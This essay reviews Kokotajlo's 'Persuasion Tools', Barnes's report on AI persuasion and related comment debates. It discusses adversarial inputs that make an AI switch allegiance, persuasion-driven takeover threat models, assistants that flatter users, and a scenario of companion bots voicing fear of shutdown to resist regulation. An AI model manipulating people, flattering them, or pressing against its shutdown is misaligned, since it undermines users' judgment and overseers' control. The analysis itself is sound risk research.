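# Daniel Kokotajlo's "Persuasion Tools": could AI persuasion decide who holds power before general AI arrives?

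## What the post says and what it counts as a persuasion tool

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* is an essay about what happens to a society when technology makes it easier to change people's minds. Kokotajlo posted it on 20 November 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality and AI risk, and on the Effective Altruism Forum. It also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety work, where it is listed first on plex's topic page *AI Persuasion*. Most writing on AI takeover concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and usually one that pursues its own goals. Kokotajlo asked whether narrower systems, good at persuasion and little else, could do comparable damage sooner. The subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", reflects this question, but Kokotajlo later called it a mistake.

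Kokotajlo had left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, and had then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, a group of about ten people working to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. The group's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* confirms that it hired Kokotajlo as full-time research staff in 2020. It lists the essay among the group's public research for that year and names "collective epistemic breakdown" from persuasion tools as a subject its researchers might take up next. Kokotajlo later joined OpenAI, left after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The essay is not a research paper, and its first line gives its "epistemic status", a label LessWrong writers use to tell readers how far to trust a text, as "speculation".

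Five months before the post, in June, Kokotajlo gave persuasion tools their own entry in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), a brainstorm of changes that might reach the world before AGI does. He wrote that present means of influencing people are crude and weak compared with what one can imagine, and that better ones might steer opinion more reliably while being less "vulnerable to the victim's reasoning and possession of evidence". With such tools, a group in conflict could quickly recruit spies among its enemies, governments could control their populations, and corporations could control their employees.

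That wording suggests manipulation that bypasses a person's reason, but several of the November essay's examples work with true statements and sound arguments. The essay opens with a remark by Wei Dai, a frequent LessWrong contributor, who imagined a system that takes any conclusion and a target audience and returns the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Those arguments need not contain lies. The essay has no one-sentence definition of a persuasion tool, but its examples imply that it is any technology that makes it easier to change what people believe, value or do, whether or not what it says is true. A second opening quotation, from the user Benquo, raises the possibility that most people already live in Wei Dai's world, where they treat an argument as a security hole and judge instead whether the person making it seems friendly.

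### Six kinds of tool

Analyzers work out which message will persuade which audience. Political campaigns and advertisers were already doing this in 2020 with focus groups, demographic data and A/B tests, in which the sender tries two versions of a message on two random groups and keeps the one that does better. Kokotajlo imagined these methods getting better and being used to guide many more kinds of content.

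Feeders, such as the algorithms that rank news feeds and Google Search results, control what a person sees. They were also everywhere in 2020, and Kokotajlo thought selective and biased reporting was a much bigger problem than the fake news and conspiracy theories that got most of the attention. A commenter on the essay argued that search is the worrying case because people who research a question alone, using sources an algorithm has picked to push one view, end up persuaded and sure that they reached the conclusion themselves.

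Chatbots half existed. Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, already showed how an operator might tune a system to keep its users engaged, and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, suggested that chatbots "might become actually good". The conjecture lay in the next step, where the owner of a bot with millions of daily users retrains it to convince them that certain governments are good, or that certain conspiracy theories are false. (The second might well be a service to the truth. Kokotajlo counts it all the same.)

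A coach advises its user on what to say next to the person they want to persuade, but never speaks to that person itself. The user gives it the history of the conversation and everything they know about the person. This was a guess in 2020, but in May 2021 Kokotajlo added a real example to the essay, a New York Times tool for getting people to vaccinate, and called it a worrying precedent.

Drugs are the odd item on the list. Kokotajlo mentions a rumour that scopolamine makes people suggestible. He doesn't vouch for it, and argues only that since alcohol already lowers inhibitions, it is not hard to imagine a drug with some similar effect. He describes a dinner at which the host slips the guest a dose too mild to notice, then makes the request that a coach has prepared.

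The last kind, the "Imperius Curse", is named after the Harry Potter spell that puts a victim under someone else's control. It is an adversarial example, the machine-learning term for an input that an attacker has designed to make a system go wrong. This one would make an AI grant a request, adopt an ideology or change sides in a conflict. Kokotajlo presumed that it would not work on humans, because an attacker can't practice on a copy of a person. An attacker who steals a copy of an AI can run huge numbers of trial inputs on it and keep the sequence most likely to succeed.

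Two of the six types, analyzers and feeders, were already in ordinary commercial use in 2020. Chatbots existed but were not yet serious persuaders, and the other three were conjecture. Kokotajlo was a little more generous, writing that most of the types already existed "in weak form". The types do not matter equally to his argument. The drugs have little to do with AI, except that AI may help to discover them, and the Curse matters only if there are AIs whose allegiance is worth stealing. Analyzers and feeders could support the argument about human society on their own if they improved enough.

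### A modest forecast

Collective epistemology is a society's shared ability to find out what is true and to notice and solve its problems. The June brainstorm listed several things that might weaken it, including better-funded online propaganda, echo chambers, political polarisation, a general decay of institutions and fiercer memetic competition. Memetic competition is the contest for people's attention and belief among memes, which are ideas that pass from person to person. The ideas that spread and stick best win, and true ideas have no guaranteed advantage. In the essay's broad sense, an ideology is a cluster of beliefs and values, such as a religion or political movement, that spreads from person to person and keeps its adherents.

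Wei Dai had listed "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane" among unusual ways AI could end in disaster. Kokotajlo quoted the line but added, to "avert eye-rolls", that this outcome was not likely. He thought persuasion tools would probably improve slowly and gradually, and that defences would improve too. The balance would shift, but not hugely, causing "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one".

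Kokotajlo added that more extreme scenarios were possible, especially in a slow takeoff, where the transition to very powerful AI takes years and weaker systems change society first. Even a small deterioration would matter, because a society that is worse at noticing and solving problems in general will also be worse at handling those of AI safety. Kokotajlo therefore called the prospect an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation, more likely without being one itself. Kokotajlo also wrote that the same decline would increase the danger of a third world war, revolutions, sectarian conflict and terrorism.

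Kokotajlo later wrote that the balance "may shift heavily in favor of persuasion tools" before other kinds of transformative AI arrive. This is consistent with a shift that "isn't huge" only if Kokotajlo considered a heavy shift possible but expected a mild one. That reading is supported by the end of the essay, where Kokotajlo again doubted that the tools would improve either suddenly or massively.

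In the essay, Kokotajlo put only one number on his confidence in the thesis. He gave 5% credence to the idea that persuasion tools are the new "Cause X", effective altruists' name for a cause they have so far overlooked that may be more important than the ones they know. "It probably isn't", he added. The 5% is his credence that persuasion tools matter even more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, which he considered extremely important. It is not his estimate of how likely the tools are to harm society, since his main forecast was that they would do some harm.

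Kokotajlo also had little hope of prevention. Many people were already raising the alarm about filter bubbles and recommendation algorithms, so the subject was perhaps not badly neglected, and the small AI-risk community might have little influence over it. He wanted people who expected public reasoning to be worse by the time powerful AI arrived to prepare by choosing AI policy strategies with that in mind. He said readers had more reason than he did to look into the matter if they thought alignment was less important, AGI was further off, or a fast takeoff was less likely.

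### The point of no return

The modest forecast gets much of its force from an earlier post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, which Kokotajlo had published by October 2020. He argued that people planning careers to reduce the risk from AI should count the years until the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to reduce that risk. They tend to count the years until an AI is in political command of the world, but the point of no return may come years before any visible takeover. The difference matters because a plan that takes fifteen years to work is useless if the outcome is settled in ten. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, had made the same point about catastrophes in general, using the example of climate change, where the time to act runs out before the effects arrive.

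Kokotajlo described three ways to pass the point without noticing. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers are close behind, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In the second, weak AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing down is politically hopeless. In the third, persuasion tools have destroyed collective epistemology "in the relevant places". AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but every question has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. The community trying to reduce the risk may have fallen apart too.

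This is what Kokotajlo meant in *Persuasion Tools* by writing that such developments "basically shorten timelines". Suppose, for illustration, that an AI would take over in 2040 and that a society needs eight years to get from the first serious warning to an effective response. The society must then start by 2032. If public debate deteriorates so that the response takes ten years, it must start by 2030, even though AI has not improved any faster. Kokotajlo thought it almost as bad if the decline were limited to people working on AI risk or to those they hope to influence.

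By the same sum, a modest loss of collective epistemology produces only a modest shortening, unless *L* was already close to the time remaining. The October post's scenario, in which collective epistemology is destroyed, is much worse than anything Kokotajlo forecast in November, so it shouldn't be used to make his forecast sound more severe.

A critic in the comments under the October post objected to the concept of a point of no return, arguing that one exists only relative to a class of interventions. The critic's example is a 1 kg ball falling from rest and a net that can stop anything with momentum up to *X*. (The comment speaks of force, but momentum is the quantity that fits.) After *t* seconds the ball's momentum is 9.8*t*, so the last moment at which the net will hold is *t* = *X*/9.8. A stronger net moves that moment later, so it makes no sense to find the date first and then use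 it to choose the net's strength. With AI, the critic argued, influence is lost in many ways at once, much of it was lost long ago, and there may be no single date worth naming.

Kokotajlo agreed that the point is relative, and replied that the post had always defined it for a "we" with some present amount of influence to lose. It comes when most of that remaining influence is gone, however much was lost before. The post had also allowed that control might slip away over several years. That answer is good enough for his purposes, because the claim that worse public reasoning leaves less room to act requires only a gradual decline, not a sharp date. But the critic's objection does affect how much room is lost, which varies with the remedy one has in mind. Persuading governments depends heavily on the quality of public debate, while a technical fix that a few engineers could install would hardly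 depend on it.

### The argument in order

Kokotajlo did not number his steps. Set out one by one, they are these:

1. Persuasion tools can become powerful before AGI exists, since persuasion does not require the full range of human abilities.
2. Defences will improve too, but they will lag behind the tools.
3. Access will be uneven, so that some ideologies, companies or governments have much better tools than their rivals.
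4. As a result, some ideologies or actors will gain lasting power, or society will lose the ability to handle the risk from AI.

The argument needs both of the first two premises. Strong tools do little harm if people, institutions and software grow resistant at the same pace, and Kokotajlo admitted that he could not tell whether the tools or the resistance had grown faster up to 2020. Premise 3 is needed only for the claim that one side could make a lasting gain. That depends on unequal access, since Kokotajlo conceded that the overall balance of power might not change if every ideology had equally powerful tools. Society could lose its ability to handle AI risk even with equal access, because two camps could make it impossible for anyone to agree on what the danger is without either gaining power over the other.

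Both outcomes fall short of the usual picture of an AI takeover, in which one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for one actor to get its way against all others combined. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the term to AGI, where it means that humans would be unable to stop the system from pursuing its goals. Kokotajlo's premises don't require such an advantage. An ideology could entrench itself for generations and still have rivals it cannot defeat. Collective epistemology could also be damaged without anyone winning, leaving governments and AI developers who can no longer be persuaded to take the problem seriously while there is time to act on it.

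## Would persuasion outpace its defences before general AI?

The first two premises are that persuasion tools will become powerful before AGI arrives and that they will improve faster than people's resistance to them. Kokotajlo's essay lists ten short reasons to expect this. A few rest on things that had already happened by 2020, while others show only that the outcome is possible. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR, examined the question at much greater length in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) and gave more space to the evidence against.

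### Printing press, radio, internet

Kokotajlo begins by observing that balances like the one between persuasion and its defences shift all the time, as the balance between weapons and armour has. Persuasion arguably gained on its defences with the printing press, then with radio, and then with the internet and big data. He mentions suggestions that printing helped cause Europe's religious wars and that radio helped the totalitarian movements of the early twentieth century, but doesn't examine either.

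The economists Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) examined the second in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*. They found that when the Weimar government broadcast its own political news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio access. The effect reversed in the campaign for the last competitive election, after Hitler had taken office and the broadcasts had turned pro-Nazi. Radio later helped the party enrol members and incited ordinary citizens to denounce Jews. But Adena and colleagues found that the propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been high, and backfired where it had been low.

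So radio did move opinion, as Kokotajlo's argument requires, but whoever ran the stations chose the direction, and unsympathetic audiences resisted. The three inventions that seem to fit the pattern also make a poor base rate, because Kokotajlo did not count the media that left the balance unchanged.

Kokotajlo's impression was that over the previous decade or so society had got worse at working out what is true, even though the internet helps people find the truth through Google Search, Wikipedia and forums. He claimed only that this was consistent with a shift towards persuasion. Barnes thought that social media probably doesn't increase polarisation, and that anyone warning of epistemic decline should meet a higher standard of proof because such warnings have usually been wrong.

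### What a machine could learn from millions of conversations

Kokotajlo's most interesting reason is that persuasion has a lot of room to improve. He suggests that some strategies are like a complicated engine, which works well once tuned and otherwise not at all. A human persuader never has enough conversations with similar people to do the tuning, but a machine might. He imagines a tool that has learned how to win people over to machine rights. It first gets them to reject the idea that we live in a simulation, then challenges them to justify their prejudice against machine consciousness. This flusters 90% of a certain demographic. The tool then makes sympathetic noises and changes the subject, and half of those flustered quietly change their minds and go along with the argument a week later. The strategy would thus persuade 45% of the demographic, against a baseline of 10%.

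The numbers are invented, and nobody had shown that such strategies exist. Barnes gives a reason to doubt that they do: our ancestors probably gained a lot by manipulating others and by not being manipulated, so evolution should have left few easy tricks. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, guessed on similar grounds that superhuman mathematics would arrive long before superhuman persuasion, but was unsure because language models already seemed somewhat persuasive. The evolutionary argument is stronger against simple tricks than against Kokotajlo's complicated ones, because natural selection could only have made people resistant to methods that somebody was using on them.

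Two further reasons concern how a machine would find those methods. First, language models make it easy to measure subtle things, such as a user's ideology, and developers can train a system towards anything they can measure easily. Second, feedback is faster. Past propagandists received late and noisy signals, if they learned from them at all, while a modern system can learn constantly from a whole population. This bears directly on premise 2, because people have defended themselves partly by learning to recognise old techniques, and that works less well if the techniques change faster than people catch on.

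Some field evidence suggests that feedback helps. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising in US general elections had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. But in a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, targeting those voters yielded 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, experience and intuition.

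That is an example of an analyzer run by people, and the gain is large by the standards of campaigning. But it came from choosing more persuadable voters to talk to, so the number of such voters limits it. It also depended on slow and careful measurement. It is easy to record what a person says at the end of a chat, but Barnes points out that they may not believe it, or may no longer believe it a month later. Feedback on lasting changes of mind is slower and more expensive to collect, even for a machine.

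Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that these effects are all small. He writes that an analyzer that makes a group's memes replicate 10% faster would be "a big deal", as would a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed. The 10% gain compounds, so after ten rounds of copying the meme is about 2.6 times as common as it would otherwise have been. The value of the 30% gain, which doesn't compound, depends on the starting success rate. A request that used to succeed 20 times in 100 now succeeds 26 times, but a campaign that has no effect gains nothing.

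### Before AGI, or just alongside it

Kokotajlo bases his case that persuasion need not wait for AGI mainly on tools already in use. He also argues that a chatbot too stupid to hold a good conversation might still be a good coach, because it would only need to predict the target's reactions. This shows that persuasion could come first, but not whether it will or by how long.

Kokotajlo's best evidence on timing was that language modelling, the branch of AI most useful for persuasion, seemed in 2020 to be advancing faster than the rest. That was true and important, but better language models bring AGI closer as well as improving persuasion tools.

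The "overhang" argument is the weakest of the ten. Research into persuasion drugs is costly, immoral and uncertain to succeed, which may be why few people have tried it outside programmes such as MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War experiments in mind control. As technology makes the work cheaper, someone may try again, make rapid progress because the field has been neglected, and prompt a series of better-funded imitators. Kokotajlo thinks the same might be true of persuasion tools in general. But the absence of powerful tools is also what we would see if they were impossible. Barnes treats MKUltra as a sign that people have looked for extreme persuasion and failed to find it, although her impression is that the programme was not especially well run. A sudden burst of progress would also conflict with Kokotajlo's own forecast of gradual improvement.

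### What a defence would have to do

Kokotajlo wrote several times that defences would improve, and a commenter asked him which ones he meant. The commenter could think of only two that would last. People might solve "meta-philosophy", the problem of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, so that their AIs could filter out arguments that were persuasive but incorrect. Or they might listen only to a group of trusted AIs and humans and block everything from outside it.

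Kokotajlo mostly agreed about the long run but thought nearer-term problems had to be solved first. He mentioned debate, a proposal in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge, but was not confident it would work. He also pointed out that the internet records conversations by default, makes them easy to find, and has produced Wikipedia. He thought the internet's overall effect had recently been turning negative and hoped it might turn back. These are aids to finding the truth, but none of them would show a reader that a particular message is manipulative.

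A filter that did so would need a definition of what to catch. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, describes one that counts an output as deceptive if it is false or leads people to false beliefs, which avoids guessing at the machine's intentions. The filter would then have to identify which beliefs are false. This is feasible for train times, but people often disagree about what is false on moral and political questions. A tool that persuades with true but selected facts may also never state a falsehood.

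Wei Dai raised this difficulty in a separate LessWrong exchange with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano argued that if an attacker's AI picks a message because it predicts the message will push him towards some conclusion, an equally capable AI on his side can make the same prediction and warn him. Dai asked about an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about ethics, carried on over a long time. Christiano granted that the attacker has an advantage here, because it can draft several natural-sounding replies and send the one that helps its cause most, while the defender sees only the one it sent. But he thought that after a few rounds the defender should notice that the errors all favour the same conclusion. Dai worried that such a filter would also penalise people who had sincerely changed their minds, so that moral progress would depend on the filters' predictions.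 Christiano thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not especially hard in principle, and compared it to computer security.

Dai has since written in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and that this may take at least several decades. If he is right, premise 2 is almost certainly true for philosophical and moral questions, unless people stop building better AI for a long time.

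Barnes gives a more practical argument for the premise. A developer can train a system to persuade by asking paid raters whether it persuaded them, but training one to explain correctly requires experts to check its explanations. Persuasion is therefore easier to improve, and a company may improve it by accident, since systems trained on customer approval will tend to tell customers what they want to hear. Barnes also thinks the order of events could decide the outcome. People who already relied on truthful assistants and filters would have protection when strong persuasion arrived. If persuasive systems spread first, their owners could take over any later effort to certify which AIs are truthful.

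### How likely Barnes thought it was

Barnes, who drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, defined *highly competent persuasion* using a scenario in which someone talks with a charismatic AI avatar for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie and can fake realistic video. The AI meets the definition if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it more than their other sources of information for at least the next few days.

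*Moderately competent persuasion* comes in two forms, and both work slowly. A companion bot is a persona made for one person. After some months, there is a 50% chance that the person has bonded emotionally with the bot and that it sways their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. The bot's owner chooses which opinions it promotes. An assistant bot earns trust by being right about everyday matters that its user can check. There is then also a 50% chance that the user consults it on questions they can't check, lets it filter their news and finds it hard to switch to another product.

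Barnes emphasised these slower forms because she thought existing persuasion was limited mainly by how little time persuaders spend with each person. A canvasser gets only a few minutes with each voter, compared with the years a spouse gets. An AI no more persuasive than a charming human could have a very large effect if millions of people talked to it every day. She noted that such habits would take several years to spread, so they matter only if takeoff is fairly slow.

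Training data would not be an obstacle. A developer could spend $100 million paying people $20 an hour to chat with an AI and then report their opinions. That would buy 5 million hours, or 30 million training examples at ten minutes each.

This sort of training also explains why persuasion might come before the more dangerous abilities. Barnes asked whether it would arrive well before AIs that can make general plans over months with enough skill to automate 90% of a chief executive's job. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours. Even if the developer scores the system by the person's opinions several days later, persuasion is much easier to learn than acting in the world over days or years. The system can also start by imitating skilled humans, and it gets useful clues from the other person's tone during the conversation.

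Barnes countered that persuasion has had a poor record so far. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The studies of propaganda and misinformation that she consulted found effects of perhaps one or two percentage points of vote share, though often from only minutes of television a week. Faked photographs have long existed without doing much harm. Commenters disagreed about whether advertising was an exception. One argued that decades of A/B tests on direct sales advertisements proved that persuasion scales. Another replied by citing a 2017 study by Johnson and colleagues, which covered 2.2 billion Google ads and found small effects.

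The poor record is good evidence against the avatar that wins someone's trust in one sitting. It is much weaker evidence against companions and assistants, because hardly anyone had tested months of daily conversation. Barnes's estimates reflect this, with 15% for highly competent persuasion and 30% each for the companion bot and the assistant bot. Each figure is the probability that the technology will be *possible* at least a year before AI can do long-horizon strategic planning, given about $100 million of effort on top of general progress in machine learning. The estimates don't cover whether anyone will build the system or whether it will do harm. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up". Taken at face value, they put the chance that at least one of the two bots will be possible between 30%, if the two always come together, and 60%, if they never do. Premise 1 requires less than this,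 and Kokotajlo replied that a more "mundane" scenario, with no impressive chatbots, would already be dangerous.

### What Barnes feared would follow

People tend to want to preserve their ideology and pass it on, but at present they do both badly because children drift away and ideas change in the retelling. Barnes expected persuasive AI to make both much easier, which would favour the ideologies whose followers are keenest to spread them. Parents worried about other people's AI would let their children see only approved material, and society might split into isolated camps that can't cooperate, or fall under stable authoritarian rule. Either outcome would leave society less able to handle dangerous technology.

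She sketched three versions of how this might look five and ten years on. In the pessimistic version, 30% of young single people have a regular AI companion within five years, and marketers pay to have it recommend their products. Within ten, companies facing regulation have their companions say they are afraid of being modified or shut down. In the central version, assistants flatter their users' opinions, nobody tries hard to stop it, and about 1% of people give money to an AI-promoted cult or chat with its AI. In the optimistic version, most people prefer AIs that independent groups have certified as truthful, and use browser extensions to screen out much of the rest.

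Barnes thought the whole threat was perhaps ten times smaller than that of standard alignment failure. She was unsure how to draw the line between the two, and suggested she might equally say that a quarter of alignment failures would involve society-wide persuasion.

The report concentrates on whether dangerous persuasion will arrive before strategic, misaligned AI, but Barnes also doubted that this was the right question. She came to suspect that the larger danger was a world where alignment is solved in a narrow sense, so that AIs do as their owners ask, but people are still not "philosophically competent" enough to keep persuasive systems from distorting how they work out what they value. Persuasion could do this damage even if it became dangerous only after AGI arrived.

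## How better persuasion could decide who holds power

Powerful persuasion tools could arrive before AGI, and improve faster than people's defences against them, without changing who is in charge. Kokotajlo's argument for a change in power also depends on premise 3, that access to the tools will be uneven, and premise 4, that either some actors will gain lasting power or society will become unable to handle the risk from AI. He argues for both by comparing ideas with living things, in a part of the essay he introduces as "hasty speculations".

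### Fewer and stronger ideologies

Kokotajlo compared memes to species in an ecosystem, where some keep to a niche, others spread or die out, and many live in rough balance until the climate changes. He treated persuasion tools as a change in the climate. People promoting an ideology could use them to convert outsiders and to protect its followers against rival ideas. Because he expected access to be uneven, he predicted "a rapid transition to a world with fewer, more powerful ideologies". Each ideology might also be more uniform, because whoever ran its tools could standardise the message and prevent breakaway sects.

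He expected the gap to keep widening, because bigger ideologies have more money and data with which to build tools, and the tools get better as more people use them. A community's chat logs, emails and demographic records become valuable because they help it learn what keeps members loyal, but a rival who obtains them can use them against the community.

This prediction fits poorly with the rest of the essay, where the tools improve gradually and the balance shifts only modestly. Compounding can explain part of the difference. Kokotajlo gave no model, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose everyone follows one of two ideologies, A or B, which start out equal in size. In each round of recruitment, A's following grows by 10% relative to B's. After *n* rounds A is 1.1ⁿ times as large as B, and its share of the population is 1.1ⁿ / (1 + 1.1ⁿ).

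| Access to the tools | A's share after 10 rounds | A's share after 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its 10% advantage | 72% (2.6 times B) | 92% (10.8 times B) |
| B catches up after 5 rounds | 62% | 62% |
| Equal access from the start | 50% | 50% |

So slightly better tools can produce a very lopsided society, and power could shift a lot even if persuasion improves slowly. How fast it shifts depends on how long a round lasts. Twenty-five rounds take about six months if each is a week of sharing posts, but about six centuries if each is a generation of children brought up in a faith. Kokotajlo's "ideologies" include religions as well as political movements, and he doesn't say which speed he has in mind.

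The result depends even more on how long the advantage lasts. If B copies A's tools after five rounds, A keeps its lead of 62 to 38 but gains nothing further. If A's size helps it improve its tools, so that its advantage grows by one percentage point each round, it has 79% after ten rounds instead of 72%. An autocracy that bans its rivals' tools might keep its advantage for as long as it stays in power. Kokotajlo thought democracies might be at a major disadvantage against such regimes, but for a different reason. He expected "scissor statements", which are designed to split a group into hostile camps, to become more powerful along with persuasion tools.

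The illustration favors Kokotajlo's argument by holding the 10% constant, even though an ideology is likely to win over the most sympathetic people first, and Nazi radio backfired on unsympathetic audiences. B also survives with 8% of the population, so the arithmetic shows one ideology becoming much stronger but doesn't show the number of ideologies falling.

### Stickier ideologies

Sam Clarke, in a comment listed in *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*, pointed out that the tools could do harm even if no ideology gained on the others. The number of ideologies might stay about the same, but each could become "sticky", so that people rarely left. Suppose, again for illustration, that A and B have 1,000 followers each and that 100 people a year switch in each direction. Both sides then acquire tools for keeping their members, and the number switching falls to 20 each way. Each side still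 has 1,000 followers, but people change sides only a fifth as often.

Clarke thought this would make reasonable debate harder and leave fewer sources that people of different parties trust. Clarke also expected it to make coordination harder, much as distrust of public health advice had contributed to vaccine and mask hesitancy during Covid. Clarke speculated about an extreme version in which moral progress stops because every group is sealed in its own bubble.

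Kokotajlo replied that "perhaps I was wrong to emphasize the change in number of ideologies". This gives up only his least secure prediction and keeps the prediction of damage to collective epistemology. Barnes's fear of isolated camps that can't cooperate is close to Clarke's version. But if everyone is stuck in their current views, nobody has gained power over anyone else, so stickiness supports only the half of premise 4 about society's ability to handle AI risk.

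### Whether to call it a takeover

Clarke also asked why the subtitle mentioned "AI takeover". The effects described in the essay looked to Clarke like an existential risk factor, or a way for some humans to concentrate power. Clarke could imagine a narrow AI with goals taking over, but not an AI without goals, because it would have no reason to.

At that point, Kokotajlo called the subtitle a mistake. He no longer remembered why he had chosen it, but guessed that he had been alluding to his earlier post on the point of no return. (The copy on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website has a different subtitle, "AI takeover without takeoff or agency?", which is no easier to defend.) But he also suggested that a world in which people use AI to entrench an ideology might count as an odd sort of AI takeover, because AIs would be "bossing everyone around".

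He developed this idea in a further comment with two scenarios. In the first, an AGI talks people into maximising the number of paperclips. Humans do all the fighting, research and administration, and from outside it looks as if one group of people is conquering the rest, but most people would still call it an AI takeover. In the second, there is no AGI, only a persuasion tool. Some people set it to promote paperclips as a joke, try it on themselves, and find that it works. Under its influence, they decide to keep using and improving it so that they never stop caring about paperclips. Humans now do the planning as well, but the world is still being remade according to values that came from a machine.

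Kokotajlo admitted that this was "super unrealistic", but he did think many people will use persuasion tools on themselves to strengthen their existing beliefs. He thought an effect of a few percentage points would be enough to matter. Since everyone is wrong about something, everyone who did this would also strengthen some false beliefs.

That describes well how people might lose the ability to correct themselves. It supports the word "takeover" less well, because in the realistic case the values come from the people and the tool only fixes them in place. Clarke's two descriptions fit the essay better than "takeover" does. Kokotajlo said he didn't care about the terminology and found it amusing.

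### Attractive values

Another commenter doubted that the problem was really about AI. The commenter called values "attractive" if people in a given environment are easier to persuade of them than of others, and argued that new technology may change which values are attractive, but usually not by much. On this view, the values that spread will probably be ones that are already common. Conflict will also spread attractive values, because usually some party to a dispute would gain by pushing any given person towards a more attractive value. Nobody could therefore use persuasion to fill the world with paperclip enthusiasts, since almost any normal human value would be more attractive.

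The commenter did see a danger in sharp changes to the environment. People generally hope to be happy with whichever values win, because deliberation favours more thoughtful versions of what they already care about, and a sharp change removes the reason for that hope. But persuasion tools are only one such change. The commenter thought the important factor may be how good people are at persuasion relative to the other skills that shape the future, and that AI does not obviously make that ratio worse.

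Kokotajlo agreed that the subject was memes and ideologies, and agreed about the paperclips. He was less sure that the winning values would be familiar ones. Biological evolution takes at least thousands of years to adapt to a new environment. Memes replicate much faster, but technology might now be changing faster still. He added that few conflicts are truly zero-sum, so the rivals might all prefer not to push people towards the most attractive values. He also didn't see why attractive values would be good, even in a stable environment. He thought beliefs might do better because contact with reality can correct them, though plenty of false beliefs seemed attractive to him too.

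His best answer was that persuasion tools give a large advantage to the ideologies that control the technology platforms. If so, the owners partly choose which ideology wins. Their choice and an idea's own appeal can both matter if a tool multiplies the appeal the idea already has. Suppose an ideology naturally spreads 5% more slowly than its rival. A tool that makes it spread 10% faster would put it ahead, since 1.10 × 0.95 is about 1.05. If the ideology naturally spreads only half as fast as its rival, the same tool would raise it to only 55% of the rival's speed. Owners can therefore choose among ideas that are already competitive, which is most of what a government or company would want, but they can't make people believe just anything.

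The commenter also considered how much such changes matter if they are permanent, which they may be, because people who hold the new values won't want to reverse them. If a future with ideal values is worth 1 and a future whose values have drifted is worth *v*, then drift loses 1 − *v* and extinction after drift loses *v*. Drift would be ten times as bad as extinction only if *v* were about 0.09, and the commenter found a value that low very hard to justify. But even at *v* = 0.5, where the two losses are equal, the commenter thought that work against the kinds of drift people don't endorse could achieve much more than work against extinction.

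### Whether the truth would win

If every side of a debate has equal access to software that finds its best arguments, perhaps the side that is right will win more often. Kokotajlo thought this possible but not probable, because two decades of widespread internet use did not seem to have had that effect. He hoped it might still happen in some domains if people set good rules for debate.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was more optimistic. The commenter argued that a few powerful groups control a new medium at first, as happened with print and radio. Others then join, and the debate slowly moves towards the truth, because the truth is the most convincing thing to say and people have some inborn desire to know it. Kokotajlo asked when these more reasonable voices would reach social media, since almost everyone in the world was already on it. The commenter suggested that some factions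 had learned to use it earlier than others, and that the rest would catch up.

Kokotajlo accepted that the truth tends to win in some debates. He listed science, business, the stock market, sports betting and perhaps military strategy, but not religion or politics. In most of the fields he listed, people suffer for being wrong. A bettor who is wrong loses money, and an army that misjudges its enemy may be destroyed, but a voter with a false belief about trade policy is hardly affected personally. If this explains the difference, giving everyone the same persuasion tools won't be enough for the truth to win. That would be a serious problem for debates about the risk from advanced AI, because decisive feedback about who was right might come only after the point of no return.

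What the tools are built to do also matters. *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety* suggests that AI motivated by truth might help end "preference falsification", where people publicly profess opinions they don't hold. It adds that central control of the AIs used in government could make it easier to maintain a single narrative. Equal access to persuaders might help prevent a single narrative, but it would do little to end preference falsification.

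### How much power

In the mildest outcome, society reasons worse and so handles all its problems worse, including AI. The essay supports this outcome best, because it could happen without any group winning or having better access to persuasion tools than others. Kokotajlo lists effects that ideological conflict already has, including suppression of science, refusal to compromise, religious wars and genocide.

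A more serious outcome is that the people who control the tools gain power at everyone else's expense. Kokotajlo expected better advertising, scams and propaganda to bring their owners money and influence. That is plausible, but how much they gain depends on how long they stay ahead, which he did not estimate. A short story by Jack Clark, which Kokotajlo later added to the essay, shows that such people need not convert anyone. Officials in London in 2030 want the public to stop discussing an unpopular rule, so they use fake messages and synthetic memes to start a quarrel with at least three sides. The plan works, and that evening the general in charge hears his teenage daughter say that she isn't sure she trusts how laws get made.

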